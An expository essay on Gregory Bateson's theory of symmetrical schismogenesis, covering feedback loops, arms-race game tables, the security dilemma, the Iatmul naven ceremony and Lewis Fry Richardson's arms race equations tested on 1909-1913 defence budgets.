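# Symmetrical schismogenesis: Gregory Bateson's theory of escalating rivalry, from New Guinea to the nuclear arms race and AI

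## Feedback, games and arms races: the ideas the subject rests on

Two villages meet at a feast, and the men of one boast of what they have done. The men of the other reply with a bigger boast, the first village has to better that, and after a few rounds both sides are making claims that none of them would have made at the start. In 1935 the English anthropologist Gregory Bateson named this kind of process schismogenesis, from Greek roots for "split" and "origin". The word means a differentiation between groups or persons that grows because each reacts to the other's reactions. The two villages in the boasting match behave alike, but the split between them grows as each becomes more hostile towards its rivals while keeping a different manner for its own people.

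In symmetrical schismogenesis, each side responds to the other's behaviour with behaviour of the same kind. (In complementary schismogenesis the response is different but fits, as when one side's submission encourages the other to dominate it further.) Bateson's 1935 article, which began the subject and was reprinted in his *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), gives only two examples of symmetrical behaviour that escalates, boasting and commercial rivalry, but it also places the nations of Europe among the groups whose relations are chiefly symmetrical. The arms race soon became the standard example. Game theory and the study of the "security dilemma" in international politics also deal with arms races, and the interest of Bateson's idea depends a good deal on whether it adds anything to them.

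Bateson (1904–1980) came to anthropology from biology. His father, William Bateson, was one of the founders of modern genetics, and Gregory took a Cambridge degree in natural sciences in 1925 and a master's in anthropology in 1930, according to the Institute for Intercultural Studies' *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)* (1982), an obituary from the journal *American Anthropologist*. In 1929 he began work among the Iatmul, a people of the Sepik River in New Guinea, and he published his book about them, *Naven*, in 1936. He then did fieldwork in Bali with the American anthropologist Margaret Mead, whom he married. He settled in the United States in 1940 and joined John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and the other mathematicians and engineers who were developing cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Later he worked on schizophrenia and on the behaviour of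 porpoises. He never held a regular post in a department of anthropology. The 1935 article apparently had little effect, according to Thomassen's *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes* (2016), and most anthropologists came to appreciate *Naven* only in the late 1950s and the 1960s.

### Positive and negative feedback

A causal loop has positive feedback when an increase at any point leads, through the loop, to a further increase at that point. For example, when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint sound, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the microphone picks up the louder sound, until within a second or two the loudspeaker howls. A loop has negative feedback when a change sets off something that opposes it. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating off when the room gets warmer than its setting and on again when the room gets too cool.

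In a 1949 essay on Bali, Bateson took over the engineers' vocabulary for these two arrangements. In a "regenerative" circle an increase in A causes an increase in B, and so on through the chain until the last variable causes a further increase in A. A "self-corrective" circle contains at least one link that runs the opposite way, so that more of one thing causes less of the next. (Strictly, the number of opposing links has to be odd, because two reversals cancel out. Complementary schismogenesis is a loop with two of them: the more one party asserts itself the less the other does, and the less the other does the more the first one can.)

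Schismogenesis is positive feedback between two parties, each of whom perceives and answers what the other does. Servais, in *Gregory Bateson*, quotes Bateson's later remark that billiard balls "do not respond to each other's responses", whereas rivals do. A struck ball moves with the energy of the blow, but a man who hears a boast supplies the energy of his own reply, and the first boast does not limit how large that reply can be.

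A loop of positive feedback can level off or grow without limit, depending largely on how strongly each side responds. Suppose that one country adds 80 warships and that each side then answers the other's additions with half as many. The rival builds 40, the first country answers with 20, the rival with 10, and so on, so the two fleets together never grow by more than 160. If each side instead matches the other ship for ship, every reply adds another 80 and the fleets grow without limit. If each side adds slightly more than the other just did, every reply is larger than the last, and the fleets again grow without limit.

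Growth also depends on supply. The howl in the hall stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full power, and Bateson wrote that a regenerative circle speeds up only if it has the energy it needs and outside circumstances permit. Growth may also set off something that was not part of the loop at the start, as when the treasury runs short or the boasters' kinsmen tire of them and pull them apart. Bateson called anything that slows or stops schismogenesis a restraining factor. Growth that no such factor checks is a runaway, and he expected a relationship in that condition to move "toward either breakdown or a new equilibrium".

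He also noted in 1949 that the same physical circuit can be regenerative or self-corrective, depending on its load and timing. This makes the theory harder to use for prediction. Evidence that two rivals respond to each other does not show that they are in a runaway. That also depends on how strong the responses are and how much they burden each side, so the same rivals may be in a runaway in one decade and not in the next.

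### Games and their equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists chess, elections, wage bargaining and the arms race as examples. Each player in a game has strategies, or possible courses of action. Every combination of strategies gives each player a payoff, a number that represents how much that player wants the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, as a combination in which no player would have gained by changing only their own move, though the outcome need not be good for any of them.

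The best-known demonstration of that is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the Air Force, persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, later added the story about prisoners and their sentences to help explain the game to psychologists. The game is easy to recast as one about weapons.

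Let two states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or to refrain. Arming costs 1. A state that arms alone gains a lead, which it values at 3, while the state that falls behind loses 3. If both arm, neither leads and both have paid. A's payoff comes first in each pair:

| A lead is worth 3 | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and 2 by arming. If B arms, A gets −3 by refraining and −1 by arming. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both arm and get −1 each, when they could both have had 0. Trust alone would not change this, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by arming. An agreement to refrain holds only if something not in the table, such as a penalty for breaking it, changes the payoffs.

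The stag hunt looks similar and works differently. Two hunters set out to catch a deer, which neither can bring down alone, and each may leave the hunt at any moment to catch a hare instead. Each prefers half a deer to a whole hare, so neither has any reason to desert a partner who stays. The danger is that one of them expects the other to desert. The arms version needs only one change to the numbers above. Let a lead be worth nothing in itself, and leave the cost of arming and the loss from falling behind as they were:

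| A lead is worth 0 | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A arms** | −1, −3 | −1, −1 |

A now does best by refraining if B refrains and by arming if B arms. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Arming guarantees A a payoff of −1, while refraining gives it 0 if B refrains and −3 if B arms, so A does better by refraining only if it thinks the chance that B is arming is below one in three. If the payoff for falling behind were −9 instead of −3, the limit would drop to one in nine, and a fairly mild suspicion would be enough to make both states arm.

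With these numbers, the boundary between the two games is the point where a lead is worth exactly what it costs. If a lead is worth less than that, each side wants to refrain if the other does, so reassurance through inspections and visible restraint can keep the peace. If it is worth more, reassurance alone achieves nothing. The weapons look the same in both games, but an adviser who mistakes one game for the other will recommend the wrong policy.

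### The security dilemma

The second table comes close to the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. States have no higher authority to protect them, so each must protect itself. The steps it takes, such as building weapons, putting forces on alert or forming alliances, tend to make other states less safe, which then respond in kind. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the result as a tightening spiral of hostility from which neither side gains.

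Nobody in this account has to be greedy or aggressive. Each state would be content to be safe, and the trouble is that it cannot be sure the same is true of its neighbour, nor can it easily arm in a way that protects without threatening. Herz, like Bateson, wrote of a vicious circle. But the circle that Herz described runs on fear, and Bateson's first example does not: a boast threatens nobody's life, and the village that lets one pass loses only its standing. (Robert Jervis later worked the dilemma up into the spiral model, in which states that want only safety misread each other into hostility.)

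### Fixed aims and changing aims

Game theory starts from payoffs that fix what the players want, and Bateson objected to this. In the 1949 essay he wrote that von Neumann's players are fully intelligent from the beginning and care about one thing, measured on a single scale, whereas human beings learn, and the rules of the game they play become part of their character. He also wrote that once people see a setting as competitive, it reduces their many values to a few very simple ones.

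Suppose two states begin in the second table, where a lead means nothing to them and they arm because each suspects the other. Over years of comparing arsenals, officers build careers on the comparison, newspapers print it, voters come to care about it, and both states start to value being ahead for its own sake. Once they value it more than the cost of arming, they are in the first table. Assurances that would have let both stop at the beginning no longer work, even if each believes them. A game theorist can describe the rivalry before and after this change, but Bateson's subject is the change itself, which he thought the rivalry produces.

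A modeller could fairly reply that a larger game can make the payoffs depend on what the players have done to each other. Someone still has to supply the rule by which past rivalry changes what the players want, though, and schismogenesis is a proposal for that rule, stated in words and without numbers. The most obvious evidence for it, two arsenals growing in step, is of little use, because one would expect the same from a prisoner's dilemma or from a stag hunt spoiled by suspicion. Bateson's theory would gain support if rivals came to want things they had not wanted before, or if a rivalry outlasted the danger that began it.

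### How the word is used now

The term schismogenesis has recently reached a wider public in a rather different sense. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), a book on the early history of human societies, the anthropologist Graeber and the archaeologist Wengrow use it for people's tendency to define themselves against one another. They imagine two moderate social democrats who start arguing and, a few heated hours later, have become a Leninist and a follower of the free-market economist Milton Friedman. They suggest that neighbouring peoples do the same over generations, so that the English try to be as little like the French as possible.

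The book's main case had already appeared in *Many seasons ago* (Wengrow and Graeber, 2018), which compared the peoples of the Pacific coast of North America. From Alaska down to Washington State, nobles gave competitive feasts of rich, greasy food and raided for slaves, who at times made up as much as a quarter of a tribe. In northwestern California, the Yurok and their neighbours had money and private property but hardly any slaves. They admired thin, hard-working men and treated gathering firewood, which was slaves' work in the north, as a religious act. Wengrow and Graeber read the southern way of life as a deliberate rejection of the northern one. The contrast is well documented, but the evidence that it was deliberate is much weaker. It is chiefly a tale from the Oregon coast about conquerors who grew fat and lazy on the labour of their captives. An observer recorded the tale in the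 1870s, when only two families of the people who told it were left. Wengrow and Graeber leave the historical sequence for others to establish.

Graeber and Wengrow's use of the term differs from Bateson's. Their 2018 definition still has the process "leading eventually to rupture", but the frontier they describe may have lasted for centuries, with no sign that the differences between the peoples on either side had to keep growing. They also write that Bateson was interested in processes within societies, though his 1935 article expressly covers contact between separate communities too. Their neighbours adopt opposite customs, whereas two boasting villages, or two states building battleships against each other, behave more alike as they become more hostile. Thomassen is referring to this growing similarity when he argues that schismogenesis is equally about "un-differentiation".

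## Bateson among the Iatmul: the first statement of the theory, 1935–1936

The Iatmul, whom Bateson studied on the Sepik River, lived in communities of between two hundred and a thousand people, had no chiefs, and had only recently given up head-hunting. Within the same villages, people responded to each other with opposite behaviour in some relationships and with similar behaviour in others. Men and women contrasted sharply in manner, while the groups of men who initiated the boys behaved alike and tried to outdo each other. Bateson built his book about the Iatmul around a ceremony called naven, which he first described without its setting so that it would look bizarre.

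### The naven ceremony

A naven honours something that a person has done. The chief performer is the mother's brother or another man, sometimes quite a distant relative, whom the Iatmul call by the same word. Bateson (1936) lists many occasions in *Naven*. A boy's first killing of an enemy brought the fullest ceremony, but a first fish, a first canoe, a journey to another village and back or the purchase of a mirror could also earn a naven. A girl might earn one by catching a fish with hook and line, cooking sago (a starch that the Iatmul wash out of palm pith) or having a child. Usually the uncle only threw some lime over the child and called out a string of his clan's ancestral names.

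When a young man in the village of Palimbai made his first large canoe, two of his mother's brothers celebrated. They put on old, filthy widows' skirts, smeared themselves with ashes and bound their bellies with string like pregnant women. In their noses they wore lumps of stale sago pancake instead of the mother-of-pearl triangles that women wore on festive days. Leaning on women's paddles, with grave faces, they hobbled about the village asking in cracked voices for their "child", for whom they had a fowl. They kept falling over with their legs apart, and the village children followed them, shrieking with laughter. The young man stayed away. If an uncle had found him, the uncle would have rubbed his buttocks down the length of his nephew's leg, a kind of sexual salute that obliges the nephew to fetch shell valuables, nominally one for each rub. When the uncles reached the canoe, they collapsed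 into it, slowly recovered, and paddled it out on the lake sitting down as women do, whereas men stand. Then they washed and put on their own clothes. The nephew got his fowl and owed a present of shells in return.

Most of the women who took part dressed up instead of down. When some children in Mindimbit had worked sago for the first time, their fathers' sisters and elder brothers' wives borrowed the men's best feather headdresses and the ornaments of men who had killed, and painted their faces white, as killers were entitled to do. Iatmul men carried a box of lime, which they chewed with betel, and grated a notched stick in it to show anger or pride. The women grated the sticks with such pleasure that one husband complained the next day that his wife had worn the notches away. They also chased and beat their nephews and their husbands' younger brothers, even inside the ceremonial houses,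 which women could not normally enter.

Bateson saw only five naven that included any ritual, none of them elaborate, and he saw the buttock gesture once, during a dance. He relied on what people told him for the grander ceremonies. In one of these, for a girl who had caught a fish, the villagers killed eight pigs. An uncle dressed as a mother lay bound to a stretcher with the girl on his belly, and she cut him loose with an adze her father handed her. Bateson interpreted this as a pantomime of her birth, though the men he asked in another village had never heard of tying a woman in labour to a stretcher.

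Kinship explained much of the uncle's behavior. The Iatmul identify a brother with his sister, so a mother's brother is in some respects a mother, and an Iatmul mother humbles herself before her son and takes pride in his success as her own. He is also the father's brother-in-law, with claims on the family that received his sister, which fits the payment of shells. But kinship did not explain why the uncle exaggerated the role or made a joke of it, so Bateson turned to the emotional tone of Iatmul life.

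### Men who perform and women who watch

Bateson called the tone of a group its ethos, meaning a system of emotional attitudes that has become standard among its members. One of his examples was a party of young English intellectuals being witty together. While that mood lasts, a sincere remark seems out of place.

Iatmul men lived much of their lives in front of an audience. Their ceremonial house, as much as 120 feet long, was their club, debating hall and dressing room for public rituals. An important man came in with a gesture or a remark, swaggering or clowning, because he knew others were looking. In debates about which clan owned which ancestors, some speakers relied on a memory for ten or twenty thousand names, and others on insults and obscene dances. The women went out before dawn, each in her own small canoe, to empty their fish traps, and they bartered the catch for sago at markets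 with much joking and very little haggling. They co-operated readily, while the men's pride made co-operation difficult. When women performed in public, though, they marched proudly in some of the men's ornaments.

This background made the ceremony look less odd. The ragged uncle was clowning as Iatmul men usually did, and the women in feathers were showing the pride they reserved for special occasions.

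Bateson then asked what kept the sexes so different. He did not think heredity could be the whole answer, because Mead had found that men and women shared a single ethos among two other peoples of the region, the Arapesh and the Mundugumor, and that the contrast took a different form among a third, the Tchambuli. In *What makes a man*, Lipset (2008) treats *Naven* as the origin of the now dominant view that societies construct masculinity. But Bateson himself rejected a purely cultural explanation as firmly as a purely biological one.

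Upbringing could explain why boys and girls turned out like their elders, but Bateson suspected that something was also pushing the sexes apart. When the men played their secret flutes behind screens, they were thinking of the women listening outside, and after a blunder they feared the women's laughter. The women's admiration encouraged the men to show off, which drew the women together to admire them. This would be complementary schismogenesis if the contrast between the sexes kept growing, but his evidence that it did was slight. His only example was that men responded to a widow's mourning songs with harsh caricature, and he admitted that he did not know how the widow responded to the caricature.

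### Rivalry among the initiators

The evidence for symmetrical schismogenesis was better. Iatmul boys went through a long initiation in which the men cut scars into their backs and then bullied them for a week or so. Two groups of initiators worked on opposite sides of the ceremonial house, each with its own novices, and taunted each other about how they carried out the initiation. One ordeal was a severe slapping called "the fish". Once, the boys had already suffered so much that the men kept postponing it, and one group's spokesman proposed leaving it out. The other group retorted that his side was afraid of how brutally its rivals would do it. The men then held the slapping immediately, and while the boys were still spitting blood, the spokesman assured Bateson that his side had been especially violent because of the taunt.

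Here Bateson could report both the challenge and the reply, though it was still a single exchange. He judged the rivalry between the initiating groups to be stable, with ritual combat and continual brawls as the norm. He had seen the kind of reaction that would drive an escalation, but he inferred the escalation itself. His method made this hard to avoid, because he explained Iatmul customs only by other customs of the same period and set their history aside.

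Initiation also gave him an example of complementary schismogenesis. The men called the novices their "wives" and bullied them into submission. Bateson thought the boys, who had grown up among women and perhaps shared their manner, provoked the men into exaggerating their own manner. He warned in a footnote that his theory of initiation went further than the facts supporting it.

### The article of 1935

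Bateson had published the theory a year before the book appeared, in the British anthropological journal *Man*. The article, "Culture Contact and Schismogenesis", contained almost nothing about New Guinea. He wrote it in reply to a committee of the American Social Science Research Council, which had drawn up a memorandum of categories for studying acculturation, the changes that follow when peoples with different cultures meet.

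Bateson objected that the committee had built its categories before deciding what problem they should solve. The categories seemed to be based on the questions of colonial administrators, such as whether force is a good thing in culture contact, or how to make a people accept a given custom. He granted that administrators needed answers, but he thought that a science could not start from such questions, just as criminology could not start by dividing people into criminals and non-criminals.

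He also denied that anyone could sort a people's customs into economic, religious and other kinds. His teacher Bronisław Malinowski and Malinowski's pupils had shown that one can describe nearly all of a culture as a way of getting food, or equally well as a way of managing sex or enforcing rules. "Economic" and "religious" are therefore points of view an observer takes, and any custom will look economic from one and religious from the other.

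Bateson proposed replacing the committee's scheme with a wider idea of contact that included contact between groups within one society, such as the sexes, the old and the young, or the aristocracy and the common people. He reasoned that when two very different communities meet, they may fuse, one or both may be eliminated, or both may survive in "dynamic equilibrium" within one larger community. He thought elimination was scarcely worth studying, except to see whether a people that destroys another acquires the habit. Equilibrium interested him most, because he thought the forces that hold two settled groups in balance were probably the same ones that produce change when the balance fails. He compared studying those forces during an upheaval to studying gravity by watching houses collapse in an earthquake.

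Bateson used this comparison to justify drawing conclusions about runaway rivalry from villages where rivalry was not escalating out of control. The inference is reasonable for gravity, because physicists can measure its strength in a quiet room and apply the result to an earthquake. Bateson had no such measurement, so the comparison supports looking for the same forces in both settings but does not show how strong they are.

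He then classified the relations between settled groups with strings of letters, each letter standing for a pattern of behaviour:

| Relationship | First group among themselves | First group to the second | Second group to the first | Second group among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical | A, B, C | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | A, B, C |
| Complementary | L, M, N | O, P, Q | U, V, W | R, S, T |
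| Reciprocal | not specified | sometimes X, sometimes Y | Y in reply to X, X in reply to Y | not specified |

In a symmetrical relationship, such as that between the boasting villages, the two groups have the same aspirations and behavior, and differ only in whom they direct them at. In a complementary relationship, such as that between an assertive group and a submissive one, both the aspirations and the behavior differ. Bateson expected a complementary relationship, if it escalated, to distort the personalities of both groups and make them hostile to each other.

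Reciprocal behaviour is unequal on each occasion but balances over many, and Bateson thought it did not tend to escalate. If one people sometimes sells sago to another and sometimes buys sago from it, the relationship is reciprocal. If the first always sells sago and the second always sells fish, he classed the relationship as complementary.

Bateson's letters classify relationships but do not represent quantities, so they do not explain why X would lead to more X. Whether a behaviour escalates depends on what it is. Boasting invites a bigger boast, but a basket of fish does not invite a bigger basket of sago. Bateson knew this and asked for a survey of the kinds of behaviour that escalate. For the complementary type, he could so far list assertiveness with submission, exhibitionism with admiration, and fostering with feebleness.

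### Five restraining factors

Bateson thought that studying what holds schismogenesis back was more important than this survey, for political reasons. He wrote that the nations of Europe were already "far advanced in symmetrical schismogenesis" and ready to attack each other. Within each nation he saw complementary schismogenesis developing between the classes, and in the new dictatorships he saw an early stage of it between the dictator and his associates, who were pushing him into greater and greater pride. War broke out four years later, but this does little to confirm the theory, because Bateson did not trace how any one government had reacted to another, and a theorist of the security dilemma would also have expected trouble.

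Bateson made five suggestions about restraint, some more confidently than others. He thought it possible that no healthy relationship is purely symmetrical or purely complementary, and that a little of the other type does much to steady it. For example, an English squire has a higher status than his villagers, and their relationship is not always comfortable, but if he competes with them as an equal in village cricket even once a year, this may have a disproportionate effect on the relationship.

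Bateson was more confident that mutual dependence could restrain a rivalry. When one people regularly supplies the sago and the other the fish, each needs the other, so a difference that might have divided them gives both a reason to stay on good terms. But a year later, in *Naven*, he wrote that schismogenesis cannot happen unless common interest, mutual dependence or social position holds the parties together. Dependence can therefore restrain a rivalry and also keep the rivals from leaving it. He said that nobody yet knew how these ties and escalation were related.

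Reciprocal dealings might also help, but he considered them "at best a very weak defense", since schismogenesis tends to get rid of them. As the nations of Europe grew more involved in their rivalries, they deliberately cut the trade in which each had been both buyer and seller, though he admitted that he was not accounting for the economic slump. Where one side dominates, each group drops half of what it used to do and settles into a single role, and the exchange that once balanced the relationship then adds to the strain.

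Bateson was certain that a shared loyalty or opposition to something outside them can stop escalation between two groups. The outside element may be a symbolic person, an enemy people or bad weather. If it is a person or a people, the combined groups' relationship with it can itself escalate. In *Naven* he added that the effect depends on the terms of the outside quarrel. A war between two capitalist states might ease the split between fascists and communists in each of them, whereas a war against Russia in the name of anti-communism might have very different effects.

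His remaining suggestion was that the people who make policy for nations and classes might become aware of the process and co-operate to deal with it. He thought this unlikely, because anthropologists and social psychologists lacked the prestige to advise governments, and without their advice governments would go on reacting to each other's reactions instead of attending to circumstances. Bateson did not distinguish rivalries that resemble a stag hunt, where understanding the process might be enough to bring about co-operation, from those that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, where it would not be.

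### The theory in *Naven*

In the book he defined schismogenesis as differentiation "in the norms of individual behaviour resulting from cumulative interaction between individuals". The article had been about groups, but Bateson now preferred to speak of individuals because he distrusted phrases such as "the reactions of the individual to society", which he thought led to nonsense about a group mind.

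He also became more exact about what makes an exchange escalate. If one man gives another an object and their culture treats the gift as a triumph for the giver, the receiver may have to give more in return. If it counts as a triumph for the receiver, something like commercial rivalry may follow. If it counts as a triumph for neither, repeated giving brings the two closer together. Anyone applying the theory therefore has to find out what the act means to the parties, because a record of the objects changing hands would not show the difference.

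In Bateson's opinion, the process goes through stages. At first the pattern seems to both parties a satisfactory answer to a difficult relationship. As it intensifies, each overdevelops one side of its character. Each then comes to resent the other as the cause of the distortion and to envy the qualities it has neglected. Eventually the parties stop trying to fit in with each other and act out of distaste for what the other has become. A belief that the end must be tragic may bring it on sooner. Bateson reasoned that, if nothing interfered, the behaviour should follow an exponential curve, like money at compound interest. He doubted that anyone could measure it in most cases, and he wrote no equations like those Lewis Fry Richardson published for armaments in 1939.

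Other processes usually interfered with schismogenesis, and Bateson now listed eight that might counteract it. He dropped reciprocity and added, among others, a sudden shift in the terms of a quarrel, as when Iatmul men's harshness turned into buffoonery, and an opposite process in which two people's reactions make them steadily fonder of each other. A culture may also limit how far schismogenesis goes. The men of Palimbai admired killers, but they still resented Malenembuk, a warrior who had died about four generations earlier, for killing every victim himself and leaving none for the others. Bateson did not list the naven ceremony among the eight, and he first presented it as a restraint on schismogenesis in the second edition, in 1958.

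Bateson expected to find schismogenesis in many settings. A man might bring his childhood dependence into his marriage, where it could satisfy both partners for a time and later make them miserable. A jealous husband's accusations and his faithful wife's constant humouring or contradicting might aggravate each other until he became ill. Bateson said he had no experience of psychiatry and relied here on conversations with the psychiatrist J. T. MacCurdy. In New Guinea he had watched people from hundreds of different cultures adopt pidgin English and much the same manner towards Europeans. Iatmul men who came home from the plantations with this manner struck him as vulgar.

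On politics, he repeated the article's diagnosis of symmetrical rivalry between nations, complementary conflict between classes, and dictators whose followers pushed them towards madness. He wrote that these processes were so large and entangled that one could scarcely study them. But he proposed looking at how far politicians were reacting to their opponents' reactions, and how far they were attending to the conditions they claimed to be putting right. Historians can look for evidence of this in the records of a particular arms race.

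### Reception and later students of the Iatmul

Bateson recalled that *Naven* had "fallen flat on its face" in 1936. One admirer, Chester Barnard of the Rockefeller Foundation, kept a copy by his bed for some years and later gave Bateson his first research grant in psychiatry. In a thesis on the book, Flavin attributes the general indifference to the British anthropology of the time, which mostly explained customs by their part in holding a society together and had no way to formulate the problems Bateson was dealing with.

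The American anthropologist Eric Silverman returned to the subject after fieldwork in the village of Tambunum, which Leavitt (2009) dates to 1988–1990. Silverman notes on a page of the Institute for Intercultural Studies that Bateson had studied the Iatmul mainly in other villages. This matters because Bateson had found the women of Tambunum and its eastern neighbours prouder and better dressed than those further west, and the contrast between the sexes less marked. His theory rests on that contrast, so its best evidence came from the western villages, especially Kankanamun.

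In *Masculinity, Motherhood, and Mockery*, Silverman reads the naven as a mockery of both mothering and manhood. He argues that the men of Tambunum idealise one image of motherhood and fear another as dangerous and defiling, and that their masculinity is a response to both. Lindenbaum, who reviewed the book, agrees that newer approaches can explain aspects of the rite that Bateson's analysis did not reveal. Silverman's reading matters for schismogenesis because, in Bateson's account, the men were responding to actual women, whose admiration could rise and fall with the performance. If the men were responding to an image of women in their own minds, the women's behaviour need not change, and there may be no escalating loop between the sexes. But Silverman's account is also hard to test, because a pair of opposite images can fit almost anything that men do.

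Michael Houseman and Carlo Severi stay closer to Bateson. In *Naven or the Other Self* they use his material and that of later observers to argue that a ritual brings contradictory relationships together in a single performance. The uncle in his rags humbles himself before his nephew while also putting the nephew in his debt, so calling their meeting either symmetrical or complementary leaves part of it out. Bateson's categories fit the initiators better, since both groups were trying to win at the same thing and said so.

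## Richardson's equations for an arms race, 1939

Bateson expected schismogenesis to follow an exponential curve, but he had no figures to test this. Arms races are better documented than boasting contests because governments record their spending. In 1939 the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) published "Generalized Foreign Politics", a monograph that models the arming of two rival sides with a pair of linked equations. That year, Bateson began trying to restate his own theory in these terms.

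Richardson was a Quaker and a pacifist. According to Watson's *Lewis Fry Richardson* (2026), he left the Meteorological Office in 1917 to do ambulance work in France. He returned after the war but resigned in 1920 when the Air Ministry took over the office. During his ambulance years he drafted a book on calculating the weather from the laws of physics and began a mathematical psychology of war. He later became principal of a technical college in Paisley, Scotland, and retired in 1940 to study war full time, turning down a chair in meteorology. In the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, the mathematician Anatol Rapoport says he thinks Richardson's interests in weather and war were connected. Weather looks like chance to anyone who does not know how air masses move, and Richardson suspected that the quarrels of nations also followed laws. He therefore left diplomatic notes, territorial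 claims and alliances out of his theory and looked for quantities that affect each other.

### The model

Let x and y stand for the warlike preparations of two sides. The Richardson model gives the rate at which each changes:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The symbol dx/dt means the yearly rise in x. The term ky is the side's response to its rival's arms, so if k is 0.3 and the rival has 100 units, this side adds 30 a year. The term −αx is the reduction caused by the burden of the arms the side already has, as people tire of paying for them. The constant g stands for grievances and ambitions that do not depend on either side's arms, and it is negative if the side is content with things as they are. The letters l, β and h are the corresponding constants for the other side.

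Richardson used these terms to work out when disarmament would last. If both sides scrap all their arms but keep their grievances, x and y are zero but g and h are not, so both start arming again at once. If only one side disarms, the other side's arms soon lead it to rearm. Peace without arms lasts only if the grievances are gone too.

### When the race runs away

Suppose the two sides have reached a balance, and one then adds a unit of arms and keeps it. The other side builds until the burden of its new arms offsets its response to that unit, adding l/β units in all. Those units would in turn justify k/α times as many on the first side, or kl/αβ. If kl/αβ is less than one, each round of building is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies away. If it is more than one, each round is larger, as with the warships in the earlier example.

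A short calculation confirms this. Let X and Y be the distances of the two sides from the balance. The grievances cancel out, which leaves dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY. Now look for a solution in which both distances grow at the same proportional rate, λ. Then (λ + α)X = kY and (λ + β)Y = lX, and multiplying these together gives

(λ + α)(λ + β) = kl

The left side equals αβ when λ is zero and rises as λ rises. If kl is greater than αβ, some positive λ therefore satisfies the equation, and the two nations can move away from the balance exponentially. If kl is less than αβ, both solutions for λ are negative, so any departure from the balance shrinks.

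In an example with k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 1, each side starts at 10. Because the sides are identical, they stay level, and both equations reduce to dx/dt = (0.3 − α)x + 1. With a burden of α = β = 0.2, kl (0.09) exceeds αβ (0.04), so the race should run away. Each side adds 2 units a year at first and has about 44 after ten years and about 138 after twenty. With α = β = 0.4, αβ rises to 0.16, and the response and the grievance exactly offset the burden, so both sides stay at 10. If they started at 30, they would fall to about 17 in ten years.

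Grievances move the balance but do not appear in the condition for a runaway. If g and h change from 1 to −1 in the example with the lighter burden, both sides are content and would rather have fewer arms, and the balance is at 10. If each side starts at 12, both climb to about 15 in ten years and keep accelerating, while if each starts at 8, both reach zero in about sixteen years. So two contented states can race each other because they started with slightly too many arms, and, as in the stag hunt, the same two rivals can end in either of two ways. Richardson suspected that much of what people call aggressive intention is only defensiveness, according to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*. His equations contain the security dilemma, eleven years before Herz named it.

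He also found that three nations can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. In the example with the heavier burden, two nations held steady at 10. If a third identical nation joins them, each responds to two rivals, so its response coefficient is in effect 0.6 against a burden of 0.4, and all three reach about 106 after ten years.

### The budgets of 1909–1913

Richardson tested the model on the alliances that fought the First World War, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, redefined x as threats minus co-operation, because the two groups traded, travelled and corresponded with each other while they armed. This allowed x to fall below zero. In practice he took each alliance's defence budget in pounds sterling and subtracted an amount, which he assumed was constant, for its co-operation with the other.

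The alliances were of similar size, so he also assumed that they had the same response (k = l) and the same burden (α = β). Adding the two equations then gives a simple prediction. If T is the total spending of all four countries,

dT/dt = (k − α)(T − C)

where C is a constant that combines the co-operation and the grievances. Plotting each year's increase against the total should give a straight line, whose slope is k − α. These are the budgets in millions of pounds:

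| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | All four | Gap between the alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 31.4 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 34.0 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 40.7 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 51.3 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 44.4 |

The total rose by £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million. Richardson plotted each increase against the average total for the two years, and the four points lay close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. The increase is zero on this line at a total of about £195 million. The positive slope means that k is larger than α, so in the model Europe was in a runaway. Spending above £195 million was £4 million, £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million in successive years, so it roughly doubled each year.

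Richardson still found the "marvelously good fit" hard to believe, and took it to mean that foreign politics then had "a rather machine-like quality", in passages that Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces. He interpreted the point where the line meets zero, £195 million, as the amount of defence spending that the good will between the alliances could have covered. The actual total in 1909 was only about £4 million higher. Rapoport reports that Richardson concluded that slightly fewer arms or slightly more trade might have sent Europe towards union instead of war. A difference of two per cent is weak support for that conclusion, especially as the line has to be extended below the lowest of the four points to find it. And because C mixes good will with grievances, we cannot tell from the figures how much of the £195 million was good will.

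Four points are weak evidence for a line with two adjustable numbers, which is why Rapoport calls the agreement "less than impressive". Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that exponential growth could equally come from inside each country, for example from arms manufacturers and armed services pressing for money, or from both sides reacting to a third party. In either case, the two alliances would not need to be responding to each other.

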